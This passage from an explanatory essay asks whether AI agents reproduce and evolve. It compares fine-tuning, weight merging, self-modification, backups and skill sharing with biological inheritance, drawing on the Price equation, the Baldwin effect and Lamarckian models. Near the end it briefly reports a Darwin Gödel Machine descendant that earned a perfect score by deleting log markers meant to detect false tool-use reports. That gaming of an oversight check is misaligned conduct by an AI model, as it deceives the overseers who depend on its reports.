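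To see what the training had changed, they removed the persona's prompt and asked each model to rate seven possible identities from −2 to +2. The score below is the persona's rating minus the average rating of the other six.

| Model | Preference for the persona |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | −1.08 |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned by the experimenters (the parent) | +0.88 |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on the persona's 50 conversations | +1.38 |
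| Ordinary Llama | +0.25 |
| Llama fine-tuned on the same conversations | +0.42 |

The change was large in GPT-4o and small in Llama. In another test, the parent had to pick its own answer from each of 50 pairs. It was right 58% of the time against the new GPT-4o and 52% against the new Llama, and guessing could have produced either score.

However, all the models in these comparisons were using the persona's prompt. When the new GPT-4o answered without it, the parent picked correctly 98% of the time. When an ordinary GPT-4o with no extra training used the prompt, the parent mistook that model's answers for its own in 78% of pairs. The prompt evidently accounted for much of the resemblance, so this test can't show how much of the persona the training passed on.

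This was reproduction rather than transformation, at least for the weights, because ordinary GPT-4o supplied the new version's starting weights and still existed alongside it afterwards. If someone had overwritten the only copy of Llama, they would have transformed an existing model without producing a new one.

The persona is harder to classify. A model that takes on a persona already existed and only changed, like a protein misfolded by a prion. But a persona, unlike a protein, is only a pattern of behaviour, so a new instance of it exists once a model takes on that pattern. So even if the training had overwritten the only copy of Llama, the persona could have gained a generation while the weights gained none. The case for counting a generation would be stronger if the new models had passed the persona on to others, but the posted results cover only one such step.

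### Models with two parents

Some models combine the weights of several others, which engineers call merging. In the simplest method, two models start from the same weights, w₀, and training changes them by d₁ and d₂. The merged model has the weights

w = w₀ + (d₁ + d₂)/2.

Two models can continue to exist after they are merged, so the merged model is a new individual with two parents. A merged model can also have three or more parents.

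Averaging weights resembles blending inheritance, the idea that offspring are an average of their parents. In 1867 Fleeming Jenkin used it to object to Darwin's theory. He argued that if a single individual had a useful new trait, its offspring would have half of it and its grandchildren a quarter, until the trait was too diluted for selection to favour. Genes aren't diluted this way because each is inherited whole or not at all. When two models are merged, a change that only one of them has is halved, and Gilestro found that this can matter in practice.

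Gilestro trained three specialists from one model, each on a different kind of task, and merged them. On fairly easy tasks, the merged model was right 65% of the time, compared with 59% for its best parent. On harder tasks, it scored 41%, the same as its best parent. Keeping the specialists separate and sending each question to the right one gave 50%, but that is a team of three models and adds no generation.

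Parent models can also be incompatible. Gilestro taught pairs of models opposite conventions for an ambiguous request, such as whether "sort this list" means ascending or descending order. On those requests, the parents scored 23 to 25% and the merged models scored 2 to 16%. Training the parents for longer on unrelated tasks did not cause a similar drop. Biologists often treat two populations as separate species when they can no longer produce healthy offspring together. By that standard, models become separate species when they learn conflicting answers to the same question, regardless of how similar their weights are.

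As with merged identity files, a merged model can be a different number of generations from the founder along each line of descent. In one of Gilestro's experiments, models merged with their own ancestor from three generations back, so the two counts differed by three. These lineages averaged 66% accuracy at the end, compared with 27% for those that merged with a contemporary from another lineage in every generation. Lineages that never merged did best, at 80%.

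### Inheriting both the weights and the lessons

One way of reproducing on Hintze's list, untested at the time, was to copy the weights and fine-tune the copy on an inherited text. The copied weights would preserve what the parent has learned, and changes to the text would supply new variation. Hintze knew of no experiment in which such a text was inherited, mutated and selected, though several come close.

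In the lineages that never merged in Gilestro's study, the child in each of six generations inherited its parent's adapter weights and trained on 300 examples of a new skill, plus 150 of skills the lineage had learned before. What the parent had learned therefore reached the child, as in the Lamarckian case that Lo and Zhao model mathematically. Gilestro also tried selection, replacing the lowest-scoring lineage with a copy of the highest-scoring one after every generation. This made little difference to the final average (80.4% with selection, 79.6% without). But Gilestro had fixed the order of the skills in advance, so the lineages had no inherited differences in their lessons for selection to act on.

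In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) evolved short descriptions of training datasets, scoring each by its effect on a model trained on the resulting data. Later descriptions inherited lessons from earlier ones. The trained models had no descendants, and each served only to test one description.

A lineage that passed on both weights and training text would go through one generation each time a model copied its weights and trained the copy, however many steps the training took. Its heritable differences would lie in both the weights and the text. If a parent altered the text after its own training had ended, its behaviour might not change, but its next child would learn from the new version. Similarly, a mutation in an animal's egg or sperm cells leaves the parent unchanged and affects only the offspring.

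## Can an agent that only modifies itself evolve?

In the week described at the start, Saturday's rewrite replaced one agent with one agent. If the agent rewrote itself every Saturday for a year and never copied itself, it would go through 52 new versions, and the last might have little in common with the first. Each version could count as a new generation or as a stage in the life of a single agent.

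Self-modification meets only two of the three conditions for reproduction in Godfrey-Smith's account. Each version of the agent brings about the next, so there is a definite parent, and the next version resembles it, so the offspring is of the same kind. These are the grounds for counting versions as generations. The third condition is that a new individual appears, but self-modification only changes an existing one. A caterpillar likewise remains the same insect when it becomes a butterfly, even though the two look less alike than most parents and offspring do.

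An agent that overwrites its own files can leave only one successor, however well it is doing, so it replaces itself without multiplying. The problem is this limit, not the loss of the old version. A bacterium also ceases to exist when it divides, and an annual plant may die after leaving a single seedling, yet both have reproduced. The bacterium left two cells, and the plant could have left two seedlings.

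Even if each version counted as a generation, natural selection would have no differences in reproductive success to act on, because each version would have exactly one offspring.

### Four agents that rewrite themselves

The Price equation shows what this means for a population. Take four agents and the same trait as before, the instruction to check work twice (z is 1 with it and 0 without). Nobody copies an agent or shuts one down. Agent A adds the instruction to its own files.

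| Agent | z before | z after | Descendants (w) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

The equation treats each agent as its own single descendant, so w is 1 for all four agents and can't vary with z. The selection term is therefore 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 0. The transmission term is the average of the changes, (1 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.25, which accounts for the whole rise.

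In the earlier example of exact copying, the mean also rose from 0.5 to 0.75, entirely because of selection, so the averages alone can't distinguish the two cases. A thousand agents that all read the same good advice and edited their instructions would change faster than almost any population under selection, but the change would be individual development, like seedlings growing taller. Under John Endler's definition of natural selection, which Godfrey-Smith quotes, the test is whether age groups differ by more than such development would lead us to expect.

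Now suppose that B's owner shuts it down because it makes too many mistakes. The mean rises again, from 0.75 to 1. Here w is 0 for B and 1 for the others, so w̄ is 0.75 and E(wz) is 0.75. The selection term is (0.75 − 0.75 × 0.75)/0.75 = 0.25, and the transmission term is zero. Under the equation, the whole rise counts as selection even though no agent has reproduced.

### Is culling natural selection?

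Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether such a loss should count. In Godfrey-Smith's culling case, a disease kills more individuals of type B than of type A while neither type reproduces.

A common textbook definition, which goes back to the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky, describes evolution as a change in gene frequencies. The disease changes these frequencies because one type is better at fighting infection, so this looks like evolution by natural selection. Opponents can reply that the definition means a change from one generation to the next, so we should wait until the survivors breed before calling it evolution.

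But it is unclear which survivors we should wait for, since in a population like ours some will have children this year, some in ten years and some never. Godfrey-Smith concludes that clear cases of natural selection include reproduction and extend over many generations, and that it is pointless to ask how small a part of the process still qualifies. His summary requires different rates of reproduction, which excludes culling, but he presents this as a decision about where to draw a line among borderline cases.

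With agents that never copy themselves, the wait would never end. On the stricter view, these agents can't evolve by natural selection at all.

He also notes that if culling is enough, heredity isn't strictly necessary. A finch that survives a drought because of its deep beak keeps that beak, but a self-modifying agent might delete the instruction that saved it. *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction* (Papale, 2020) describes Pierrick Bourrat's "temporal heritability", which measures how well a trait persists in a population, whether because its bearers survive or because they pass it on to offspring. It would be low for self-modifying agents that often rewrote the traits under selection, and culling would then have little lasting effect.

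### Populations of survivors

Bourrat calls things that can last but can't reproduce "survivors". One of his examples is beach sand. When granite weathers, its feldspar and mica turn to clay while the quartz grains change little, so the sand that reaches the shore is mostly quartz. The remaining grains are on average more resistant than the original mixture, although none of them has reproduced.

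*From survivors to replicators* (Bourrat, 2013) describes six computer models in which each individual has a fixed chance of surviving each step, drawn at random between 0 and 99%. The first model started with 5,000 individuals that could not reproduce, and they soon died out. With these settings, we would expect about 410 to be left after ten steps and 18 after a hundred. Selection would meanwhile raise their average chance of surviving a step from about 50% to 91% and then 98%.

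The other models added reproduction and heredity piece by piece. In Models 2 to 5, Bourrat placed one individual that could have offspring among 4,999 that couldn't, and random deaths kept the population from growing much beyond 5,000.

| Model | What offspring can inherit | Result of a typical run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Nothing, not even the ability to have offspring | Extinct after about 700 steps |
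| 3 | The ability to have offspring, which at most 20% of them receive | Back to full size by about step 100, but the best survivors stay at about 5% of the population |
| 4 | The same, plus the parent's exact survival chance | The best survivors take over within 150 steps |
| 5 | As in Model 3, but mutations can make the ability pass on more or less reliably | After about 104,000 steps, more than 99.5% can reproduce |

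Copying normally restores a population's numbers and also passes on the parents' chance of survival. Model 3 restored the numbers but gave each newborn a random survival chance, so the success of its parents made no difference. Selection began to build on past success only in Model 4.

In Model 6, every individual could reproduce from the start, but survival chances weren't inherited at first. Mutations could raise or lower an individual's survival chance, and could also make offspring inherit it more or less faithfully. For about 130,000 steps, the average survival chance rose slowly, from 50% to 57.5%. Once inheritance was nearly perfect, the average rose quickly to the maximum.

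In Models 5 and 6, mutations modified living individuals in place, between births. These changes mattered in the long run because the individuals also had offspring.

Bourrat concludes that reproduction and heredity needn't be there from the beginning, because selection can produce them in a population of survivors that mutate. His models support the first step, in which a survivor acquires the ability to reproduce, less well than the later ones. He put in an individual that already had this ability, along with the highest survival chance and fertility that the model allowed. He didn't model how often such a mutant would appear before the last survivor died.

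### Selection through persistence

Several philosophers and biologists go further than Bourrat and treat lasting longer as a form of evolutionary success in its own right. Frédéric Bouchard's main example is the quaking aspen, which can live for thousands of years. In his view, an aspen can evolve because some of its parts persist longer than others, and reproduction is only one way a living thing can succeed. *Ecosystem Evolution is About Variation and Persistence, not Populations and Reproduction* extends this approach to whole ecosystems.

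Papale objects that the aspen isn't a case of evolution without reproduction. Its trunks and cells produce new ones that inherit their small differences, so the parts reproduce even if the whole tree only grows. Similarly, a single agent could keep a folder of skills, duplicate the useful ones with small changes and delete those that fail. The skill files would then have generations, and selection could act on them, even though the agent itself had no generations.

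The biologist W. Ford Doolittle applied selection through persistence to the Gaia hypothesis, the idea that life on Earth helps to keep the planet habitable. Arthur and Wilkinson (2026), in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, describe his work as an attempt to make the hypothesis respectable. The standard objection is that there is only one biosphere and it does not reproduce. Doolittle answers that a biosphere that has lasted a long time has had more chances to pick up features that help it last. Nicholson, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *Alternative mechanisms for Gaia*, compared simulated biospheres of this kind with others that survived by pure chance, and found that the process can raise a biosphere's chance of survival.

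If the oldest agents on a network are the hardest to break, the fragile ones may have failed early, or the survivors may have had time to repair their own weaknesses. In the Price equation, the first effect would belong to the selection term and the second to the transmission term.

Zhang and Li (2025), in *Defending the Importance of Lineage-Forming Reproduction in Evolution by Natural Selection*, point out that even defenders of the standard view generally accept a weak form of selection among things that don't reproduce. The dispute is over whether something as complex as an eye could evolve that way.

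### The limits of culling

Culling quickly uses up a population. If half of the remaining agents fail in each round, a population of 100 falls to 50 after one round, 25 after two, and about one after six or seven.

Repeating the rounds also achieves little. Arthur compares this sort of process to pouring gravel through a stack of ever finer sieves, where the finest sieve alone would give the same result. If the agents don't change and the weakest half always fails, seven rounds of halving leave the same agent as picking the best of the hundred in one round.

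Self-modification removes part of this limit. The agents that survive a round can rewrite themselves before the next one, which creates new differences to select among, and the last agent may be better than any of the original hundred. But rewriting doesn't replace lost agents, so the population can only shrink. Self-modification can still delay extinction for a long time. If the agents become so robust that only 1% fail per round, losing half of them takes 69 rounds instead of one, and getting down to the last agent takes about 460.

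### One agent on its own

The last agent could still go on improving. Arthur uses a model based on an example of Richard Dawkins's to show how much a single changing thing can achieve. A combination lock has 23 wheels, each showing a letter, and the target phrase is METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL. Someone who spins all the wheels at random once a second would need about 10²⁵ years to hit the phrase. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, this single lock reaches the phrase in at most about ten minutes, without producing any offspring.

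Arthur calls this cumulative selection and gives three conditions for it. The thing's features must vary at random, some of its states must last longer than others, and the variation must not be so great that it destroys earlier gains. Natural selection in a population meets these conditions. According to Arthur, so does training a single neural network, even though a gradient step adds no generation. An agent could meet them by making random edits to its own files, testing each one and undoing those that made it worse.

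The third condition is easy to break. Suppose each rewrite adds one useful instruction but has a 10% chance of dropping each existing one. The agent will stall at about ten useful instructions, because by then it loses them as fast as it gains them. At a 1% chance of loss, it will stall at about a hundred.

A lone agent also has to survive its own edits. In Rong He's tests, about 1 in 60 text edits failed. At that rate, an agent that nobody could repair would have about an even chance of surviving 41 edits. About half of the Darwin Gödel Machine's code edits failed, and at that rate the agent would have the same chance of surviving its first edit.

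Arthur accepts that biologists reserve the word "evolution" for populations, and doesn't count every kind of improvement as cumulative selection. People don't learn French, for example, by making random sounds until a French speaker responds. An agent that works out why it failed and corrects the cause is closer to a language student than to someone trying random combinations on a lock.

### What copying adds

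Copying replaces lost agents and lets more agents build on a useful edit. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance per round of making a particular useful edit, and that a second edit, just as rare, helps only agents that already have the first. An agent that has made the first edit but can't copy itself will take 10,000 rounds on average to make the second. If its copies fill 100 machines, one of them will make the second edit after about 100 rounds on average.

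The advantage of having many copies shrinks as edits become better aimed. An agent that could see what its first edit still lacked might make the second straight away, so a hundred copies would add little beyond protection against fatal mistakes.

A population can also recover its numbers without any agent reproducing. Papale discusses the philosopher Mathieu Charbonneau's thought experiment, in which a machine makes bacteria that can't reproduce. It exposes them to a hazard, records how many of each type survive, and makes a new batch in the same proportions. An owner could do this with agents by noting which instructions the survivors had and writing new agents to match. On Papale's account, this is natural selection in the full sense, because the population keeps a record of past selection and makes up its losses.

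Zhang and Li disagree. They argue that the bacteria in one batch don't descend from those in the last, and that the researcher does all the work, like helpers under the water who move a swimmer's arms and legs. They limit their argument to biology and leave open whether culture works differently. The owner's agents come in successive batches, but they have no parents because each is written from scratch, so there are no generations to count.

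### Backups and restarts

Few people would let a valuable agent overwrite itself without keeping a backup of the old version. In-place modification can then become a lineage, depending on how the owner uses the backup.

| What happens | Agents running afterwards | Generations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent overwrites itself, with or without an unused backup | 1 | 0 |
| The new version fails, and the owner deletes it and restarts the backup | 1 | 0 |
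| The owner starts the backup while the new version keeps running | 2 | 1 |
| The agent starts five edited copies, and only the best one is kept | 1 | 1 |

Restoring a backup after a failure is a repair, like resuming a crashed training run from a checkpoint. If version 52 breaks and the owner goes back to version 40, the next rewrite produces a second version 41, but there is still only one line of descent.

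But if the owner also keeps version 52 in storage and may return to it, version 40 has two lines of successors. Either can continue without the other, even if the owner never runs both at once. Similarly, a plant whose seeds sprout in different years has more than one offspring. If the owner regularly returns to whichever stored version worked best, some versions will have several successors and others none, so selection can act among them.

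Counting the agents before and after isn't enough to tell whether a generation has passed. With the five edited copies, as with Saturday's rewrite, there was one agent at the start and one at the end. But there were six in between, and the final agent is the offspring of the first. If the agent had tried the same five edits one at a time on its own files, undoing each before trying the next, it might have ended up with exactly the same text without a generation passing.

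Many programs update themselves in a way that falls between replacement and reproduction. The old version starts the new one, checks that it works and then shuts down, so both run for a few seconds. If the old version could have kept running independently, this is a birth followed by a death. If it can only hand over its work during those seconds, replacement seems the better description.

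## When does something learned in one lifetime become inherited?

An agent that only rewrites itself keeps what it learns for as long as it survives. If it also copies itself, its offspring can inherit some of that learning, which rarely happens in animals. A woman who learns the piano between the births of her two children gives the second no more musical ability through her genes than she gave the first.

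### The germ line and the body

In 1889 the biologist August Weismann proposed that an animal's germ cells and body cells do separate jobs. Germ cells produce eggs and sperm and carry heritable information to the next generation. Body cells keep the animal alive but add nothing to its offspring's genes. According to *Do plants have a segregated germline?* (Lanfear, 2018), the two types separate early in the development of most animals, and from then on offspring can't inherit mutations from body cells.

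A second obstacle to inheriting a learned skill is that piano practice changes the connections between brain cells, not the genes. To pass the skill on, the body would need a way to convert those connections into DNA changes that would produce the same connections in a child. Koonin and Wolf (2009), in *Is evolution Darwinian or/and Lamarckian?*, conclude that no such mechanism exists. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, explain that genes affect behaviour only through development and learning, a process too complicated to run backwards.

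The first obstacle is weaker in plants. Biologists usually assume that plants set their germ cells apart late, so a mutation in a growing shoot can end up in pollen or seeds, as with the oak branch mentioned earlier. Lanfear doubts that the evidence supports this for plants in general. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Cell Lineage Tracing Reveals Early‑Segregated Germline in Plants* (2026) describes an experiment on thale cress, a small weed, in which some germ cells separated before the plant branched and others only when its flowering shoots formed. But even when a plant passes on a mutation from a shoot, it hasn't passed on anything it learned.

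A bacterium has no separate reproductive cells, so its daughter cells inherit changes to its DNA. Many bacteria also have a defence system called CRISPR, which stores pieces of invading viruses' DNA in the bacterium's own. Its descendants inherit these pieces and use them to recognise the same viruses. Koonin and Wolf (2016), in *Just how Lamarckian is CRISPR-Cas immunity*, consider this arguably the most compelling candidate for Lamarckian inheritance, in which offspring inherit characteristics that a parent acquired during its life.

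Even single-celled organisms may have something like a germ line. In *Can Unicellular Organisms Sequester a Germline?*, Vadlamudi and Aanen (2025) suggest that baker's yeast does. They hypothesize that most yeast cells lose the ability to reproduce once the sugar runs out, while a few keep dividing and produce resting cells that can found new colonies. They also describe ciliates, whose single cell contains two kinds of nucleus. One kind runs the cell and leaves no descendants, and the other stays inactive until the cell needs it for reproduction.

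### What an agent's offspring receives

An agent has no fixed germ line. Its offspring inherit whatever the copying process copies, as it was at the time of copying.

Suppose an agent handles orders from a supplier. During one session it works out that the supplier writes dates with the day first, so 03/04 means 3 April. At first this information exists only in the agent's context window, the text its model can take in at one time. The agent then saves a note to its memory file and copies itself. Later it learns that the supplier's prices leave out tax, and saves that too.

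| Step | What the parent has learned | What a copy started now would receive | The same, if copying wipes the memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Works out the date format | Dates | Neither | Neither |
| 2. Saves a note about it | Dates | Dates | Neither |
| 3. Copies itself | Dates | Dates | Neither |
| 4. Learns about tax and saves a note | Dates and tax | Dates and tax | Neither |

The offspring from step 3 knows about dates but not about tax, because the parent learned about tax after the copying. A second offspring, started after step 4, would know about both. The two are siblings, each one generation from the parent, although they inherited different things. In animals, by contrast, whether a parent learns something before or after giving birth makes no difference to what its young inherit through their genes.

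Step 1 assumes that copying transfers only the agent's saved files. If it also transferred the session transcript, the offspring could read how its parent had worked out the date format, even though the parent never wrote a note.

Wiping the memory has much the same effect as Weismann's separation, but it blocks only what the agent keeps in memory. If the agent had added the date format to its operating instructions, or fine-tuned its weights on examples of it, the offspring would inherit it. The owner can also change what is inherited at any time by changing the list of files to copy. An owner who starts every new agent from an untouched master folder has set up the same arrangement that ciliates have, in which one version does the work and another supplies the offspring.

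An offspring with a wiped memory may soon learn the date format anyway, without having inherited the knowledge, because it handles orders from the same supplier as its parent. Endler's definition of natural selection, which Godfrey-Smith quotes, deals with this problem by requiring a link between parents and offspring that is at least partly independent of their shared environment. For the agent, the simplest check is to ask the offspring about the date format before it sees any orders.

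The review *CRISPR* gives two requirements for Lamarckian inheritance: something outside the organism must cause a specific heritable change, and that change must help the organism deal with whatever caused it. The note about dates meets both if it is included in the copy. A random change to the weights fails the first requirement, and a note with the wrong date format fails the second.

An agent can write down what it learned for its offspring to read, so it mostly avoids having to run development backwards to find which inherited change would produce a learned trait. The problem remains when offspring inherit only the instructions for building and training them. In Hintze's models, which are built from a short text, a parent that acquired a skill would have to find a change to the text that made training produce the same skill in its child. Hintze's untested alternative, copying the weights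 and fine-tuning the copy, avoids this because the copied weights already contain the skill.

### The Baldwin effect

Learning can affect evolution even if offspring don't inherit what was learned. In 1896 James Mark Baldwin suggested that animals able to learn a useful behaviour would survive and reproduce, which would allow time for the evolution of genes that produced the behaviour without learning. Hinton and Nowlan tested the idea with a simulation.

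Each simulated organism had 20 possible connections in its brain, and only one arrangement of them was useful. Twenty genes controlled the connections, and each gene could be 1 (correct), 0 (incorrect) or ? (left to learning). An organism with any 0 could never succeed. The others tried random settings for their question marks and stopped if they found the right combination.

Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, give the details. There were 1,000 organisms, each with up to 1,000 guesses. At the start, a quarter of the genes were 1, a quarter were 0 and half were ?. An organism that found the answer on guess g had a fitness of

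w = 1 + 19(1 − g/1000),

while one born with all 20 connections correct had a fitness of 20, and one that never succeeded had a fitness of 1. The chance that a guess was right halved with each extra question mark. The table applies the formula to organisms with no incorrect genes.

| Question marks | Guesses needed on average | Chance of success within 1,000 guesses | Average fitness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
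| 15 | 32,768 | 3% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | Almost 100% | 19.4 |
| 0 | None | Already correct | 20 |

Without learning, an organism with 19 correct genes does no better than one with none, so selection can't favor any organism until one has all 20 right. With learning, each question mark that turns into a 1 raises fitness a little. Hinton and Nowlan compare this to looking for a needle in a haystack while someone tells you when you are getting close. Only about three of the first 1,000 organisms would have had no incorrect genes (0.75²⁰ is about 0.003), but these could succeed by guessing, and their descendants spread.

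Average fitness reached about 11.6 after 50 generations, compared with an expected value of about 1 without learning, according to *How to Shift Bias*. Hinton and Nowlan report that evolution without learning never solved the problem.

However, Fontanari and Santos point out that the original simulation showed only that selection favours the ability to learn. The Baldwin effect also requires the learned behaviour to become innate, and many question marks remained at the end. This may be because replacing the last five question marks raises fitness by only 3% (last two rows of the table). In one of their own runs, every organism had a question mark at one position by generation 91, so none could be born with the whole answer after that.

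The simulation ran until every organism had the same genes. All 20 correct genes took over in 16.7% of runs, after an average of 2,026 generations. Without learning, the estimated chance of this is about one in ten million. Learning therefore had a real effect, but the correct genes still failed to take over in five runs out of six. Learning helped most at around 256 guesses per lifetime, because more guesses made the behaviour easier to learn and so reduced the advantage of being born with it.

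The advantage of learning also depends on how the organisms reproduce. Hinton and Nowlan's organisms mated, which could break up a correct set of genes as soon as one appeared. *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (2014) disputes how much learning sped up evolution, and calculates that evolution is quite fast when organisms reproduce asexually. Most agents copy their files whole, so their lineages are closer to the asexual case.

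Lamarckian inheritance would have been far quicker. Suppose an organism has 15 correct genes and five question marks, and it guesses the right settings for those five. With ordinary copying, its child inherits the question marks and needs about 32 more guesses. If the child inherited the learned settings instead, it would have all 20 connections correct at birth, one generation after its parent learned them.

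Agents could show either pattern. If copying preserves the note about dates, the next agent knows the date format from the start, but if copying wipes the memory, every new agent must work it out again. Agents whose instructions happen to include a useful hint, such as "check how each supplier writes dates", would work it out sooner. If this led their owners to copy them more often, chance edits to the instructions might eventually add the whole answer to them.

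Hinton and Nowlan argue that in a hard search, one learning trial can help evolution almost as much as producing a whole new organism. Even if trials are that useful, they add no generations, however many occur in one lifetime.

### How much faster is inherited learning?

In Lo and Zhao's model, each individual chooses between two actions, only one of which works in any given generation. Those who choose correctly have m offspring and the rest have none. Everyone faces the same conditions, so a lineage in which everyone always makes the same choice dies out the first time that choice fails.

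Let f be the share of a lineage that chooses the first action, and p the chance that this action works. The lineage grows by a factor of mf when it works and m(1 − f) when it doesn't. The average logarithm of its growth is therefore

I(f) = log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

This is highest when f equals p. If the first action works 60% of the time, 60% of the lineage should choose it. Growth regret is the growth that a lineage loses by behaving differently:

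R(f) = I(p) − I(f) = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

In their main example, p changes from 0.4 to 0.6. A lineage that keeps its old behaviour has a regret of 0.081, which means that it grows about 8% less per generation than it could. At the start, one individual in 10,000 already has the new best behaviour. The rest can catch up in three ways:

- Under Darwinian evolution, each lineage's behaviour stays fixed, and the better-adapted lineage gradually replaces the other.
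- Under Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn. In the example, each generation closes 10% of the remaining gap between its behaviour and the best one, and its offspring start from there.
- Under agent-directed evolution, individuals first generate variants of themselves, each of which closes a random share of the gap, up to half. An evaluator keeps the best variant, which then learns as in the Lamarckian case.

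| Mechanism | Behaviour of the poorly adapted lineage after one generation (target: 60%) | Generations until regret falls to 10% of its starting value | Until it falls to 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Darwinian | 40% | 125 | 145 |
| Lamarckian | 42% | 11 | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | About 46% | 3.4 | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants | About 50% | 2.0 | 3.9 |

Darwinian evolution is slow here mainly because the well-adapted lineage starts out rare. With an advantage of 0.081 per generation, it takes about 114 generations to become as common as the poorly adapted one. Inherited learning avoids this wait because the poorly adapted lineage can improve instead of being replaced.

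But the ranking doesn't always hold. Lo and Zhao prove that it holds in the long run if learning closes more than a share 1 − e^(−Δ) of the gap in each generation, where Δ is the starting regret. In the example, that share is 7.8%. To rank the populations by the number of generations they need, the proof also requires a strict enough target. When learning closes only 1% of the gap per generation, the Lamarckian population needs 223 generations to reach the 1% level, compared with 145 for the Darwinian population. Slow learning is worse than none because it narrows the difference between the lineages, so selection has less to act on. Easy learning slowed selection in a similar way in the Baldwin simulations.

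The model also assumes, in agents' favour, that every variant moves in the right direction and that the evaluator always recognises the best one. Real edits, such as those made by the Darwin Gödel Machine, are less reliable.

Lo and Zhao also find that when the evaluator has the wrong target, the agents approach it as quickly as they would the right one, and producing more variants gets them to the wrong target sooner. Suppose the best behaviour is 60% but the evaluator rewards 50%. Regret falls from 0.081 to about 0.020 and stays there, although the evaluator's scores show steady progress.

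Selection can still correct the mistake, because it depends on how many offspring individuals actually have. But the well-adapted lineage would need roughly 450 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population. The correction takes longer the closer the wrong target is to the right one. Selection would have nothing to spread if no individual had the right behaviour to begin with.

Lo and Zhao give an example from the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its developers used markers in an agent's logs to detect when the agent had falsely reported using a tool. One descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers. Any offspring copied from that agent would have inherited this behavior along with its useful skills.

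### Skills passed between living agents

Bacteria can also pick up genes from other living bacteria. Biologists call this horizontal transfer, in contrast to vertical inheritance from parent to offspring. Agents can do the same by sending each other a skill file or a page of notes.

Suppose one of eight agents has a useful skill. In one version, each round, every agent with the skill gives it to one agent without it. In the other, each agent with the skill copies itself once per round, and the rest make no copies.

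| Round | Agents with the skill, if they share it | Agents with the skill, if they copy themselves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 of 8 (12.5%) | 1 of 8 (12.5%) |
| 1 | 2 of 8 (25%) | 2 of 9 (22%) |
| 2 | 4 of 8 (50%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |
| 3 | 8 of 8 (100%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |

Sharing spreads the skill faster, but no generation passes because the same eight agents remain throughout. In the Price equation, the whole increase is in the transmission term. If one of the eight later copies itself, its offspring will inherit the skill vertically, even though the parent learned it from a neighbour.

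This kind of sharing already happens on a large scale. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 of its agents had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about fluid flow. Lo and Zhao describe how the agents shared intermediate findings, built on promising results, and reached the solution in about 88 hours. A finding that spread to all of the agents would have changed every one of them without adding a generation.

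Human culture spreads in much the same way. Children learn their first language partly from their parents, but also from friends and teachers, and a new word can pass through a dozen people in an afternoon without a new generation being born. To study how the word evolves, we would trace who learned it from whom, and the resulting tree would differ from the speakers' family tree.

In people, genes and culture travel by different routes. A child receives its mother's genes before birth and learns her language afterwards. In agents, both can travel in the same file. The note about dates is inherited if it comes with the files that start a new agent, and horizontally transferred if a running agent receives it.

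Culture can also make children differ from their parents in a predictable way. Strict parents might raise children who become lenient parents in reaction. Similarly, an agent that noticed its reports were too long could tell its offspring to be brief. If the agents with the longest reports then had the most offspring, reports would get shorter in the next generation. Godfrey-Smith suggests that such reversals may be common in cultural inheritance. They count mathematically as a response to selection, but they don't allow small improvements to build up. This is why his summary of natural selection assumes that offspring resemble their parents.

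### Does variation have to be random?

Darwin gave most weight to random variation, which arises whether or not it would be useful. An agent that notices a mistake and writes itself a correction is instead making a directed change. Some theorists think Darwinian evolution requires randomness, and Godfrey-Smith cites a 1999 paper by Joseph Fracchia and Lewontin, *Does Culture Evolve?*, as an example. On that view, a lineage of agents that improves through such corrections isn't evolving by natural selection.

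Godfrey-Smith's conditions don't require variation to be random. He argues that selection can act on variation that tends in one direction, even a helpful one, although selection may then explain less of the result. He also sees no theoretical difference between natural and artificial selection, so it doesn't matter if an owner's choice or a test result determines which agents are copied.

CRISPR shows how hard it would be to draw a line. In the bacterium *Streptococcus thermophilus*, the system seems to store pieces of DNA almost at random. Most of them come from the bacterium's own DNA, which makes the system attack its own cell, and the few cells that store a piece of the virus survive. In *E. coli*, a different version of the system takes 100 to 1,000 times as many pieces from foreign DNA as from the cell's own. Koonin and Wolf call the first process Darwinian and the second Lamarckian,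 with a continuum between them. *Darwin's goldmine is still open* calls it misleading to describe CRISPR as Lamarckian. Koonin and Wolf answer such critics partly by arguing that the mechanisms that direct the changes themselves evolved under selection.

Agents' edits also vary in how well they are aimed, from the Darwin Gödel Machine's apparently undirected edits to the well-aimed revisions by a model that had seen the correct answer. A rule that counted only undirected changes would require measuring how well each edit was aimed before deciding whether its lineage was evolving.

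In Lo and Zhao's example, selection accounts for nearly all of the drop in regret in the Darwinian population and almost none of it in the Lamarckian one. In the Darwinian population, the well-adapted lineage has to grow from one in 10,000 to about 90% before regret drops to 1% of its starting value. In the Lamarckian population, the model's equations imply that this lineage typically reaches only about 1.5 in 10,000, because the others learn to behave as it does. In both populations, though, a generation passes each time the individuals reproduce.

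## Do published models of AI evolution count the same thing?

In a mathematical model of evolution, each pass through the equations is one generation. Applying the model to real AI systems means choosing which real event a pass stands for, and recent papers use different events. Lo and Zhao's comparison of Darwinian and Lamarckian adaptation counts cycles of improvement, while Hintze's experiments count steps from one trained model to the next. Two other models from 2026 use still other units.

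### A generation as a product cycle

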